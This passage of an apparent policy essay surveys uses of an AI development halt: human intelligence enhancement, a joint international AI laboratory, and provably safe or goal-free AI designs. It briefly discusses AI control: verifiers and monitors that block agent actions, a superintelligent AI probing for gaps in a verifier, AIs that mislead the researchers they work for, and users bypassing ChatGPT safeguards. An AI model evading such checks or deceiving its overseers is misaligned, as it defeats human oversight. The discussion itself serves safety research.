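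The larger obstacle is turning such a cell into a healthy child. Eggs and sperm carry a pattern of chemical marks on their DNA that controls which genes an embryo uses as it develops. Cells grown in a dish don't reliably have that pattern, and nobody fully understands how to restore it. In 2024, Benson-Tilsen called this the main bottleneck. The problem was still open in April 2026, when his *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) listed reproductive epigenetics, the study of these marks, among the research he wanted funded. Conception, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, which would solve a closely related problem.

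Cloning a very gifted person would remove the need to predict intelligence from genes. But Gwern points out in *Embryo selection* that many countries forbid cloning, that scientists have barely studied it in humans, and that it could not produce anyone more gifted than the best available donor.

### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. One idea is to edit a living person's brain cells so that they carry more of the favourable variants. Researchers would have to get the editing machinery into a large share of the brain's cells without harming them. The effect would also be weaker than in an embryo, because many of the relevant genes act during development and the brain's most flexible years are over. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He also mentions transplanting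 more than 100 million neurons into a brain, which would require risky surgery and cells that nobody can yet grow to a high enough quality. Another idea is to find signalling molecules that might reawaken childhood learning, but he hasn't looked closely enough at this last idea to say whether it makes sense.

Some people with paralysis use brain implants to type and move a cursor. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that faster connections to a computer would make anyone much cleverer. People can already get about as much text from a screen as their brains can absorb, and loading knowledge directly would require scientists to decode how the brain stores thoughts, which they can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in using electronics to connect distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. Existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a single brain would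 need more than a million for a major effect. Linking two people might take a hundredth as many. Present electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

In whole-brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain and run it as a program, then improve or speed up the copy. Scientists partly understand what a neuron does within a second but know little about its slower changes, which learning depends on. One reader of the overview on LessWrong, a discussion site, thought emulation was closer than Benson-Tilsen had suggested, and cited a 48% chance by 2039 on the prediction market Manifold. Another replied that such markets are unreliable for anything more than a year away.

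Brain emulation also fits badly with a halt. A half-finished emulation could show others how to build general AI, and a finished one would not be limited in size by a skull. Emulation is also the method whose effect on motives worries Benson-Tilsen most, because engineers would fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever worked, and the parts of the brain most involved in values are especially hard to copy. Inspectors under an agreement like MIRI's would have to decide whether a very large computer running an improved human mind counted as a forbidden AI.

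### When the research could begin

The table shows when enhanced researchers could start work, counting from the first year of a halt. It assumes a child needs about 26 years from conception to the start of serious research. The last column adds ten years of alignment work, a figure chosen only for illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a significant number of years or decades.

| Route | Method ready | Research starts | Ten years of research done |
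|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection as now on sale | Year 2 | About year 28 | About year 38 |
| Editing or repeated selection in cells, if well funded | Year 5 to 10 | Year 31 to 36 | Year 41 to 46 |
| The same, after one cautious trial generation | Unknown | About year 50 | About year 60 |
| An adult method, if one worked by year 15 | Year 15 | Year 15 | Year 25 |

Only the technology in the first row already exists, and a child conceived that way in year two would gain a few points at best. The second row rests on a guess by Benson-Tilsen. In the discussion under his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he wrote that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. He works in the field, so he has reason to be optimistic about it. The third row comes from a reader who expected regulators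 to require that a first, lightly modified generation grow up healthy before anyone attempted gains of 20 or 30 points in a second. He called his figure of 50 years a wild guess.

Researchers could work on the missing biological steps now, before any halt, and each year they saved would shorten the halt by a year. Benson-Tilsen thinks general AI may be decades away, and that the preparation could therefore be useful even if governments never agreed to stop.

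A plan that used only adult methods would not have to wait for children to grow up, and might take about 25 years. The people treated could already be trained researchers, and they could consent, which an embryo can't. A gain of 30 to 45 points would also bring a mathematician who started at 150 much closer to Benson-Tilsen's target than it would bring an average person. The year in the last row is an assumption, chosen to allow for the decade or so that ordinary medical trials often take. Nobody has shown that any adult method raises the intelligence of healthy people by anywhere near 30 points, so a government planning a halt could not predict when such a method would be ready.

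### Asking for a technology that scientists want to hold back

The most powerful genetic methods produce changes that a child passes on to later generations. The one known attempt to edit children in this way caused a scandal. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos, trying to change a single gene to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. His edits did not reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy, and the girls had no medical need for them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

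In May 2025, three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Their main concern was safety, since an error in editing an embryo would affect the person for life and could pass to descendants. If governments adopted the moratorium and allowed editing for intelligence as soon as it ended, the first such child would be conceived in 2035 and would start research in about 2061. Regulators would probably allow editing against grave diseases long before they allowed it for IQ.

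The call left open edits to an adult's brain, which no child would inherit, and the choice among unedited embryos. But in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening to choose among embryos. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies elsewhere have called such screening premature and reckless, although scientists are divided.

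Campaigners would be in the awkward position of asking governments to hold back AI because scientists can't show that it is safe, and to speed up the genetic engineering of embryos, which many scientists want to hold back for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a failed edit harms a child and its descendants, while a failed superintelligence kills everyone. That answer is less useful to a politician who needs votes for a halt from people who oppose designing children. Benson-Tilsen himself calls genetic engineering of embryos the most politically contentious method on his list.

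### Whether cleverer people would be safer

Kokotajlo objects that many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very clever. Benson-Tilsen has tried harder to answer this objection than any other. He made the case for enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), then collected the arguments against it in part 2, including some that he rejects.

The most serious problem that human enhancement poses for a halt is that it would help the AI research that is harder to restrict. Some research scales up known ideas with enormous training runs, which inspectors can find. Other research looks for new ideas and needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Extra intelligence would speed up this second kind more, because it is short of ideas. A compute cap does little against it, and the restrictions in MIRI's draft depend on watching the few people able to do it,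 whose number enhancement would increase.

Alignment research might also gain less than capabilities research from the same talent. Capabilities researchers can test an idea quickly, combine it with others and divide the work among many teams. Benson-Tilsen says alignment researchers mostly have to understand one constraint before they can see the next. He concludes that alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research also benefits from many who are somewhat cleverer than average. If he is right, the modest intelligence gains now on sale would help capabilities research more than alignment.

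Part 1 of his case briefly uses what philosophers call the reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one by coincidence, so raising it should help. The first step is doubtful because a less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to build superintelligence, which would give advocates of a halt the extra time they want.

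His stronger argument is that doing damage requires less understanding than doing good. Someone who only wants a powerful AI can keep trying until it works, but people who want a safe one may get only one attempt, so foresight is more useful to them. He also expects much smarter researchers to see the danger as near and concrete, and to make it embarrassing for less smart ones to carry on.

One reader offered evidence against that hope. Several million people probably have IQs above 145, the reader wrote, and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. Good strategic judgement may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question that he was still thinking through. He guessed that enhancement would still be very valuable, and that it would also be worth finding ways to influence other traits,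 for example through good parenting. The reader's evidence is suggestive at most, since people ignore a risk for many reasons and nobody knows how people as intelligent as Benson-Tilsen is aiming for would behave. But it is directly relevant because Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people who are better at judging their own errors, and no company selects embryos for that. The companies' scores predict results on reasoning tests, and no comparable test for wisdom exists.

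Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry with a three-year-old who suddenly has the strength of an adult. The result would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Enhanced children might also differ from others for non-genetic reasons. Parents who use a controversial technology early may be unusually confident and willing to ignore rules, and might raise their children to be the same. A society that persecuted such children could make them hostile to it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly smarter humans would still be far closer to other people than any AI is. That is a convincing answer to the danger of deliberate harm, but a weaker one to the danger of overconfidence, which has caused trouble among people with normal motives.

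The remaining objection is that enhancement would concentrate power. The first generation of enhanced people might form a close community and make the same mistakes, while everyone else trusted them too much. A participant in the discussion of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) would fund enhancement only as a hedge, and only if it were available to people of every class and country, since otherwise it would create unbridgeable inequalities.

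Yudkowsky and Soares call the fear of a power grab reasonable. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and place them in an institution with well-designed incentives. This could work with adults, whose conduct others have watched for years, but it is much harder with embryos, because nobody can yet tell which of them will grow up kind. Benson-Tilsen thinks that restricting the technology to a chosen few would be impractical and probably wrong, and he assumes that any method would be open to everyone. Under the genetic route, parents would therefore decide which enhanced children were born, and governments would learn only some 25 years later how many of them wanted to work on alignment.

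## Time to set up one international AI project

Solving alignment would not settle who may build superintelligence. If governments lifted a halt for everyone, companies and countries could start racing again, and a hurried developer might skip the precautions the halt had made possible. Under one proposal, governments would use the halt to set up a laboratory that they ran together, then permanently ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else.

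### From Hogarth's island to a twenty-year plan

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, brought the idea to a wide audience in April 2023 with an essay in the Financial Times. He feared that "God-like AI" could escape human control and destroy humanity, according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). He pictured an island, a highly secure facility cut off from the internet, where scientists would do the most dangerous research. Governments would outlaw attempts to build such systems anywhere else, and nothing would leave the island until its makers could show that it was safe. A newspaper column reposted by Today in the Markets says he wanted an international agency modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to end the race among private companies. Two months after the essay, the British government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce.

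In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an institution based on the island idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Member countries would forbid anyone but the consortium to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that MIRI's researchers proposed two years later. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs, so governments could order them to block the large ones. Members would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or factory equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They would lower the limit as better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

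Hausenloy and colleagues did not address how to get governments to agree. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would ban large training runs at home and later join their bans in a treaty. *Taking control* (2023), published the same month, adds an argument about democracy. Companies now decide for themselves when further development is safe, whereas in this version world leaders and AI experts would decide together.

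In 2024 Miotti's group, ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and create regulators strict enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, they build international institutions so that the restrictions last despite rivalry between states and attempts to evade them. One of these institutions is GUARD, a joint laboratory with a ban on competitors. People would develop powerful AI under human control only in the third phase. They would use a science of intelligence that doesn't exist yet, with ways to measure what a system can do and engineering methods that make it safe by design.

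ControlAI thinks its first set of measures would work for twenty years if governments carried them out properly. One reader of the plan thought that watching large data centres would do little to stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Another objected to a rule against AIs that improve other AIs, which he expected to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI answered that the rule is narrow, applying only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation and not to code that people write. A reader pointed out that this definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. It is therefore hard to accept that the rule is narrow, although a rule that exempted today's leading kind of AI would not have protected anybody.

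### Versions with and without a halt

Later proposals use a joint project for different purposes. MIRI proposes setting one up near the end of a halt, as one of the conditions for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues reject it as a substitute for the halt, because an international body would know no better than anyone else how to align advanced AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sorts AI systems by risk. Developers could build risky systems under licence and very risky ones only in an international joint laboratory, but no one could build extremely risky ones until adequate safety measures existed. The laboratory would therefore operate alongside a partial halt.

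The most detailed design is *An international project to develop AGI*, which the research non-profit Forethought published in January 2026. It proposes a project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. Members would start building AGI without waiting for a halt and forbid everyone else to build it. They could then slow down when AI began to improve very fast. Forethought puts a high value on being able to stop even briefly during that period.

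Other projects that people compare with CERN involve no ban. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls on a group of "bridge powers" to build advanced AI together, citing CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, so that they keep their sovereignty and gain more say in how the world governs AI. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed a €100 billion "CERN for AI", according to a headline that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites. Such a project might be good for its members, but without a ban on everyone else it would add a competitor to the race rather than provide a way to end a halt.

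### Members, votes and keys

The table compares the MAGIC proposal with Forethought's, which treats several questions that the earlier paper left open.

| | MAGIC | Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to every country, perhaps with the US and China as founders | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others may buy in, including China |
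| Votes | Not specified | In proportion to investment, with 52% for the US |
| Who builds the AI | The project's own scientists | One or more companies under contract |
| Rule for everyone else | No training above 10²⁴ operations | No training above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval |
| First products | Scientific tools, and safe models no more capable than existing ones | AGI |
| Sharing of gains | Equitably among members | Mostly by investment, with 10% of shares set aside for countries that keep the rules |

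Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would found the project with close allies and countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry. The proposal favours democracies because each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. It assumes that the United States would refuse a smaller share than it could get. Other founders could bargain too. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print advanced chips and could threaten to withhold them. In return for joining, the United States would get money, talent and a secure supply of chips.

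The allies' influence depends on the voting rules. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules to train into it, would need two-thirds. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, just enough to reach 67% together with the United States. But private companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, which would carry no votes. If they bought all 23% and the count left out non-voting shares, the United States would hold 67.5% of the votes and could make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits that rule.

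Poorer countries may not accept voting by investment. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank adopted weighted voting after the Second World War, and developing countries pushed back against it in the 1960s and 1970s. Forethought admits that its scheme underrepresents most of the world's people but defends it as possibly the best deal on offer. Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that no one would use AI against their sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

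Whoever holds a model's weights can run it, so custody of the weights matters as much as the votes. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep them in one of the most secure buildings on Earth, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Staff would work in separate groups, submit to monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaks. Forethought would instead encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founding countries. A technique called secret sharing can split a key into, say, nine pieces so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing. No government could then take the model and use it alone. Forethought would also put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of each founding country a switch to shut down all the data centres, though it concedes that Washington might refuse. A milder version would let each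 country disable only its own share of the chips.

Secret sharing protects model weights better in storage than in use. Running the model means reassembling the weights in a computer's memory, and whoever controls that computer could try to copy them. So the founders would need inspectors, or hardware they all trusted, at every site that ran the model.

The two designs also differ over what to build. MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them easier to understand and limit. They would make a model more capable only after proving the current one safe, and if they couldn't prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. To benefit members early, they would also build specialised scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and could share the results with every member at almost no cost. Forethought's *The International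 AGI Project Series* (2026) would restrict less. It recommends a monopoly only on the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and would encourage everyone to develop AI that helps with forecasting or moral reasoning. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones, and there is reason to doubt it, because today's general-purpose models learn many skills from the same training.

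### CERN, ITER, Intelsat and the Baruch Plan

Campaigners most often compare the project with CERN. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* quotes an article that says MAGIC would take AGI away from private firms just as CERN brings physics into an international body. CERN shows that countries can pool money and scientists for decades. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, less than ten years after a war in which some of them had been enemies. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and no government has had to fear how another might use a newly discovered particle.

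CERN has never had a monopoly either. The United States ran rival particle accelerators for decades and began building one larger than CERN's, which Congress cancelled in 1993. Other countries have no machine like CERN's Large Hadron Collider because it is expensive, not because a treaty forbids it. MAGIC would keep its most important work secret and depend on a ban, so it would resemble CERN mainly in its budget arrangements and international staff.

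ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a joint engineering project of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed the agreement in 2006 and expected to start the machine about ten years later, but the schedule published in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034. Much of the delay comes from how the partners divided the work. Each wanted its own industry to learn, so they supply components instead of cash, and in 2022 engineers found that some of the steel sections didn't match closely enough to weld. Still, Russia and the Western members kept building it together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

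Slowness would matter less to an AI project if the ban on everyone else held. A twenty-year delay would even suit people who want more time for alignment research. But if some developers evaded the ban, a project as slow as ITER would fall behind a secret or rival one, and its members would have a reason to leave. ITER's members also expect to learn everything the project discovers, but Hausenloy and colleagues would vet MAGIC's research before sharing it even with member countries, because a method that makes a small, safe model more capable might do the same for a large, dangerous one.

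Intelsat is the best precedent for shared control of a valuable technology. In 1964 the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it invited its allies to share the ownership. Votes were based on use of the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The American company COMSAT managed the system for the first 15 years and began with about 61% of the votes. Other members disliked the arrangement, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40%. The United States gave up its majority, and Forethought hopes it would do so again with AGI. The draft treaty for AGI also starts with temporary terms, which members must replace within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

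The example is a weaker guide to handling rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist safely, so nobody had to force the Soviet Union to join or stop. An AI project that left out China would have to force it to do one or the other. China could buy shares in Forethought's version, but it would be joining a body whose founders are American allies and whose rules it could not change.

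Governments faced a similar choice in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in the authority, and it was already working on its own bomb.

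*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign for a joint AI laboratory, calls the Baruch Plan the most appropriate model and says it nearly achieved its goal. The plan won ten of the twelve votes in the UN Atomic Energy Commission in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But it needed Soviet agreement above all, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than three years later.

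A government that is behind in AI would have the same suspicions. It would have to open its data centres and stop its own projects while the leader kept a head start in people and knowledge, and trust the leader to share later. Two differences make an agreement on AI somewhat more likely. In 1946 the United States already had a working weapon that it could control, whereas nobody has superintelligence, and a government that built it might lose control of it. A halt would also require the leader to stop at the same time as everyone else, so the others would not have to disarm first. These differences would persuade only leaders who believe that AI could escape control. A government that regards superintelligence as a very powerful weapon has the same reasons to refuse as the Soviet Union had.

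### Whether one project would be safer

A joint laboratory would start with the alignment problem unsolved. Its scientists would know no more than the companies do today, and many would come from those companies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that such a project reduces the danger only indirectly, by letting people spend more on safety without falling behind. The project would still have to decide when further development was safe, though under much better conditions. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little evidence that their safer designs will work. They also expect those designs to be weaker than ordinary ones for the same computing power. This is a reason for the ban, since buyers would otherwise prefer the stronger, less safe product.

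A project without competitors could still be in a hurry. The governments that had paid for it would want results, and few people on the staff of an organisation created to build AGI would think it should never do so. One reader of the ControlAI plan suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry and shorten the dangerous period. This would bring in money, but also investors who lose out whenever the project pauses. In MIRI's proposal, the project starts only after alignment research has a record of success, which avoids some of this pressure but requires a longer halt.

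The objection that the project would concentrate power is harder to answer. Forethought thinks that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Finke adds that the project might become more powerful than any one of its member states, which gives those states a reason not to create it. Scher and colleagues defend their own agreement against a related charge by arguing that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good argument for stopping the race but a weaker one for the laboratory, because a halt could continue without a laboratory and give no one that much power.

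Forethought's safeguards against this are the divided weights, the temporary charter and a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person. They would work only if members used them against the strongest partner. The note's author remains hesitant about the whole idea, partly because of the risk of concentrated power. He has grown more hesitant since he first wrote it, because he now thinks AI may improve itself less explosively and ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

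Members could also compete inside the project. Each government would want its own citizens to learn the methods, and some would pass them home. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading with so many partners, and that this could be enough to defeat the idea. Hausenloy and colleagues answer worries about secrecy by citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The American military kept its purpose secret from the public although 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. His case is a warning about joint projects in particular because he came with the British team.

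Kokotajlo's team rejects a single laboratory in its Plan A because it wants comparable AIs from several companies to monitor one another. Rodriguez and Cox note that the plan also has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and checks on other countries, using monitoring hardware that might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. This weakens one argument for a single laboratory, since inspectors who could stop everyone else from training large models could probably also hold several companies to a common limit.

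A monopoly would still have fewer sites to guard and fewer people who knew the dangerous methods, but it would lose the independent checks, so a mistake that its leaders shared might go unnoticed. Rival teams within the project could partly replace those checks by examining each other's claims of safety. At CERN in 2012, for example, two separate teams with different detectors announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day, and each result confirmed the other. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a small network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Such teams or laboratories would still answer to the same governments, which might all want to hear that the system was safe.

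The two arrangements would also leave countries in different positions if the treaty collapsed. Under Plan A, the United States and China would each still have powerful AIs of their own. If the members of a single project had divided the weights among themselves, none of them could run the model alone, but a country that left would keep its chips and the engineers who had helped build the model.

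## Time to build a different kind of AI

Plan A and a joint laboratory would both start from the kind of AI that companies build today, which people would then have to learn to control or align. Some researchers think this is a poor use of the time. They would rather spend it developing AI that is safe by design, so that nobody has to train an agent and then try to find out its goals.

They don't all call for a halt, but their designs would benefit from one. The designs are far behind the agents that companies already sell, and a company that switched to one of them while its competitors didn't would probably lose its customers.

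### Proof in place of testing

The most demanding approach is to prove mathematically that an AI stays within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can't give enough confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges that Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

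Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, where he led a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. It has three components.

| Component | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A model that experts have fully audited, or that provably follows from the laws of physics |
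| Safety specification | Defines mathematically which effects are acceptable | Human judges' impressions | Formal rules that cover every relevant harm |
| Verifier | Checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification | A set of tests | A proof that people can read and check |

The guarantee may be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks every output before it takes effect. Regulators or rival governments could examine and dispute the assumptions, so Finke considers such proofs as a possible test for relaxing a treaty's limits.

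### What a guarantee covers

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to steer a linen cart along its corridors at 1 metre per second. The specification is that the cart must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model assumes that the cart can stop in one second, travelling half a metre as it brakes, and that its sensors detect everyone nearby ten times a second. It also assumes that people may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

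The proof is short. In the second that the cart takes to stop, a person walking towards it covers at most 2 metres and the cart covers half a metre, so the cart must start braking at least 2.5 metres from the person. The gap can shrink by at most 0.3 metres between two sensor readings. The cart is therefore safe if the verifier blocks any command to move while someone is within 3 metres. The verifier needs no information about how the AI chooses its route.

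A child running at 4 metres per second breaks the proof, and so does a wet floor or a faulty sensor. Suppose that in any given minute the probability that one of the assumptions fails is at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for such cases:

probability that the cart keeps the rule for *n* minutes ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the bound is 99.86% for a day and only 59% for a year of continuous use. For a 99% bound over a year, the hospital would have to know that the assumptions fail no more than about once a century. The cart would probably do much better than the bound, since most running children would be nowhere near it. But the hospital can't prove the value of ε. Staff would have to estimate it by watching the corridors, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to replace.

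The bound is also less useful against an opponent. Children don't run in order to defeat the proof, but a superintelligent AI trying to get past the verifier would look for situations the model leaves out. A failure rate measured in ordinary use would then be a poor guide.

Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simple backup system that takes over if it is. They would also approve some systems only for a limited period. The hospital could renew the cart's approval each morning, for example, and withhold it after a flood.

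### Whether anyone can write the model and the rule

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI that advises millions of people or runs a company. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can allow for a whole range of behaviour, as the cart's model does for walkers, instead of predicting what people will do. The proof then has to hold for the whole range. This works well for avoiding collisions but less well for advice, because almost any advice could do harm if the model allows for every way a person might respond to it.

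They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could plan reliably, which is possible only in a world that can be modelled accurately. That may be right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no one could audit. They acknowledge that accuracy and readability may conflict in models of human behaviour. Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

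Writing the specification is also difficult. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm, and whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also choose something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but such a measure tends to stop working once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the rule from people's judgments doesn't fully solve the problem, because however many judgments researchers collect, many different rules can fit them.

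Dalrymple and colleagues answer that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help people write and criticise one. Both points are fair, but a mistake in the statement is more dangerous when there is a proof that the AI satisfies it, because people are more likely to trust the result.

The approach looks strongest for narrow tasks with clear rules. Engineers might build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or an AI chip that works only in one place, expires after a set time or stops on a remote signal. These chips would also help inspectors enforce a halt, so this research could be useful long before anyone knew how to prove that a general AI was safe.

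### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building proof checking into computers and other machines. It starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it.

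Developers would first train a neural network to discover how to do a task. They would then write a specification, turn the network's method into ordinary code and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to do the coding and proving while people control the specification. They report that in 2022 an AI from Meta proved 82.6% of the theorems in one standard collection, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier. AI has since become much better at mathematics, so finding proofs may no longer be the main obstacle.

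Getting the method out of the network is probably harder. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify directly. They hope automated interpretability tools, which try to work out what the parts of a network do, will translate those workings into code. They expect that powerful AI systems will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. No one has yet turned a whole language model into readable code, and much of what such a model can do may have no compact form.

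They would extend the checks to physical equipment. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the terrorists would need a proof of safety to run the design program, to synthesise the DNA and to fly the drones. The first priorities would be nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

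Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. This is true in mathematics, but a proof about a machine holds only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row, which a proof about the software would not account for. The proposed remedy is hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, with proofs that also cover the physics of the device. Someone would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip as designed.

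### An AI that predicts and doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues propose a highly intelligent system called Scientist AI that has no goals and can only estimate probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose control of an AI only if it is intelligent, can act in the world, and has goals of its own.

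One part of the system, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. Each theory gets a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it has to explain the data much better to reach the same weight. The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally long and fit the evidence equally well. One predicts no serious harm, and the other predicts a 40% chance of it. The inference machine should report 20%. Ordinary training may lead a network to settle on one theory, and if it settled on the first, it would report that the drug was safe.

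The designers also want Scientist AI to separate what people write from what is true. A language model learns to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as a fact to explain. One possible explanation is that the drug is safe, and another is that the writer wants to sell it.

Several features are meant to keep goals from developing. The system would train on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the world, and keep no memory between questions. A forecast can still change events, as when a prediction about an election influences voters. Users could therefore ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. Bengio and colleagues also expect the weighting to work against theories with hidden agendas, since an agenda makes a theory longer without making it more accurate. They say this needs more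 research.

Scientist AI could guard an agent by listing the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimating the probability that the agent's proposed action breaks at least one of them, and blocking the action if that probability is too high. A vague rule would therefore make the guard more cautious. The guard would have to be at least as capable as the agent, so developers would have to improve it whenever they improved the agent.

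Researchers could also use Scientist AI to study alignment. It could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would decide whether to run them. This would help with a serious weakness of Plan A, which relies on AIs that may be trying to mislead the researchers they work for. An honest predictor could still be wrong, but it wouldn't deliberately make errors that its users were likely to miss.

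Most of this is still a plan. The designers can show that the system would approach the correct probabilities with unlimited computing power, but any real system would only approximate them. It might also fail to generate the theory under which an action is harmful, so its average would leave out that danger. Starting from all existing scientific theories would reduce this risk but not remove it. When Bengio and colleagues published the plan, researchers had tried the main training methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

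### What LawZero is building

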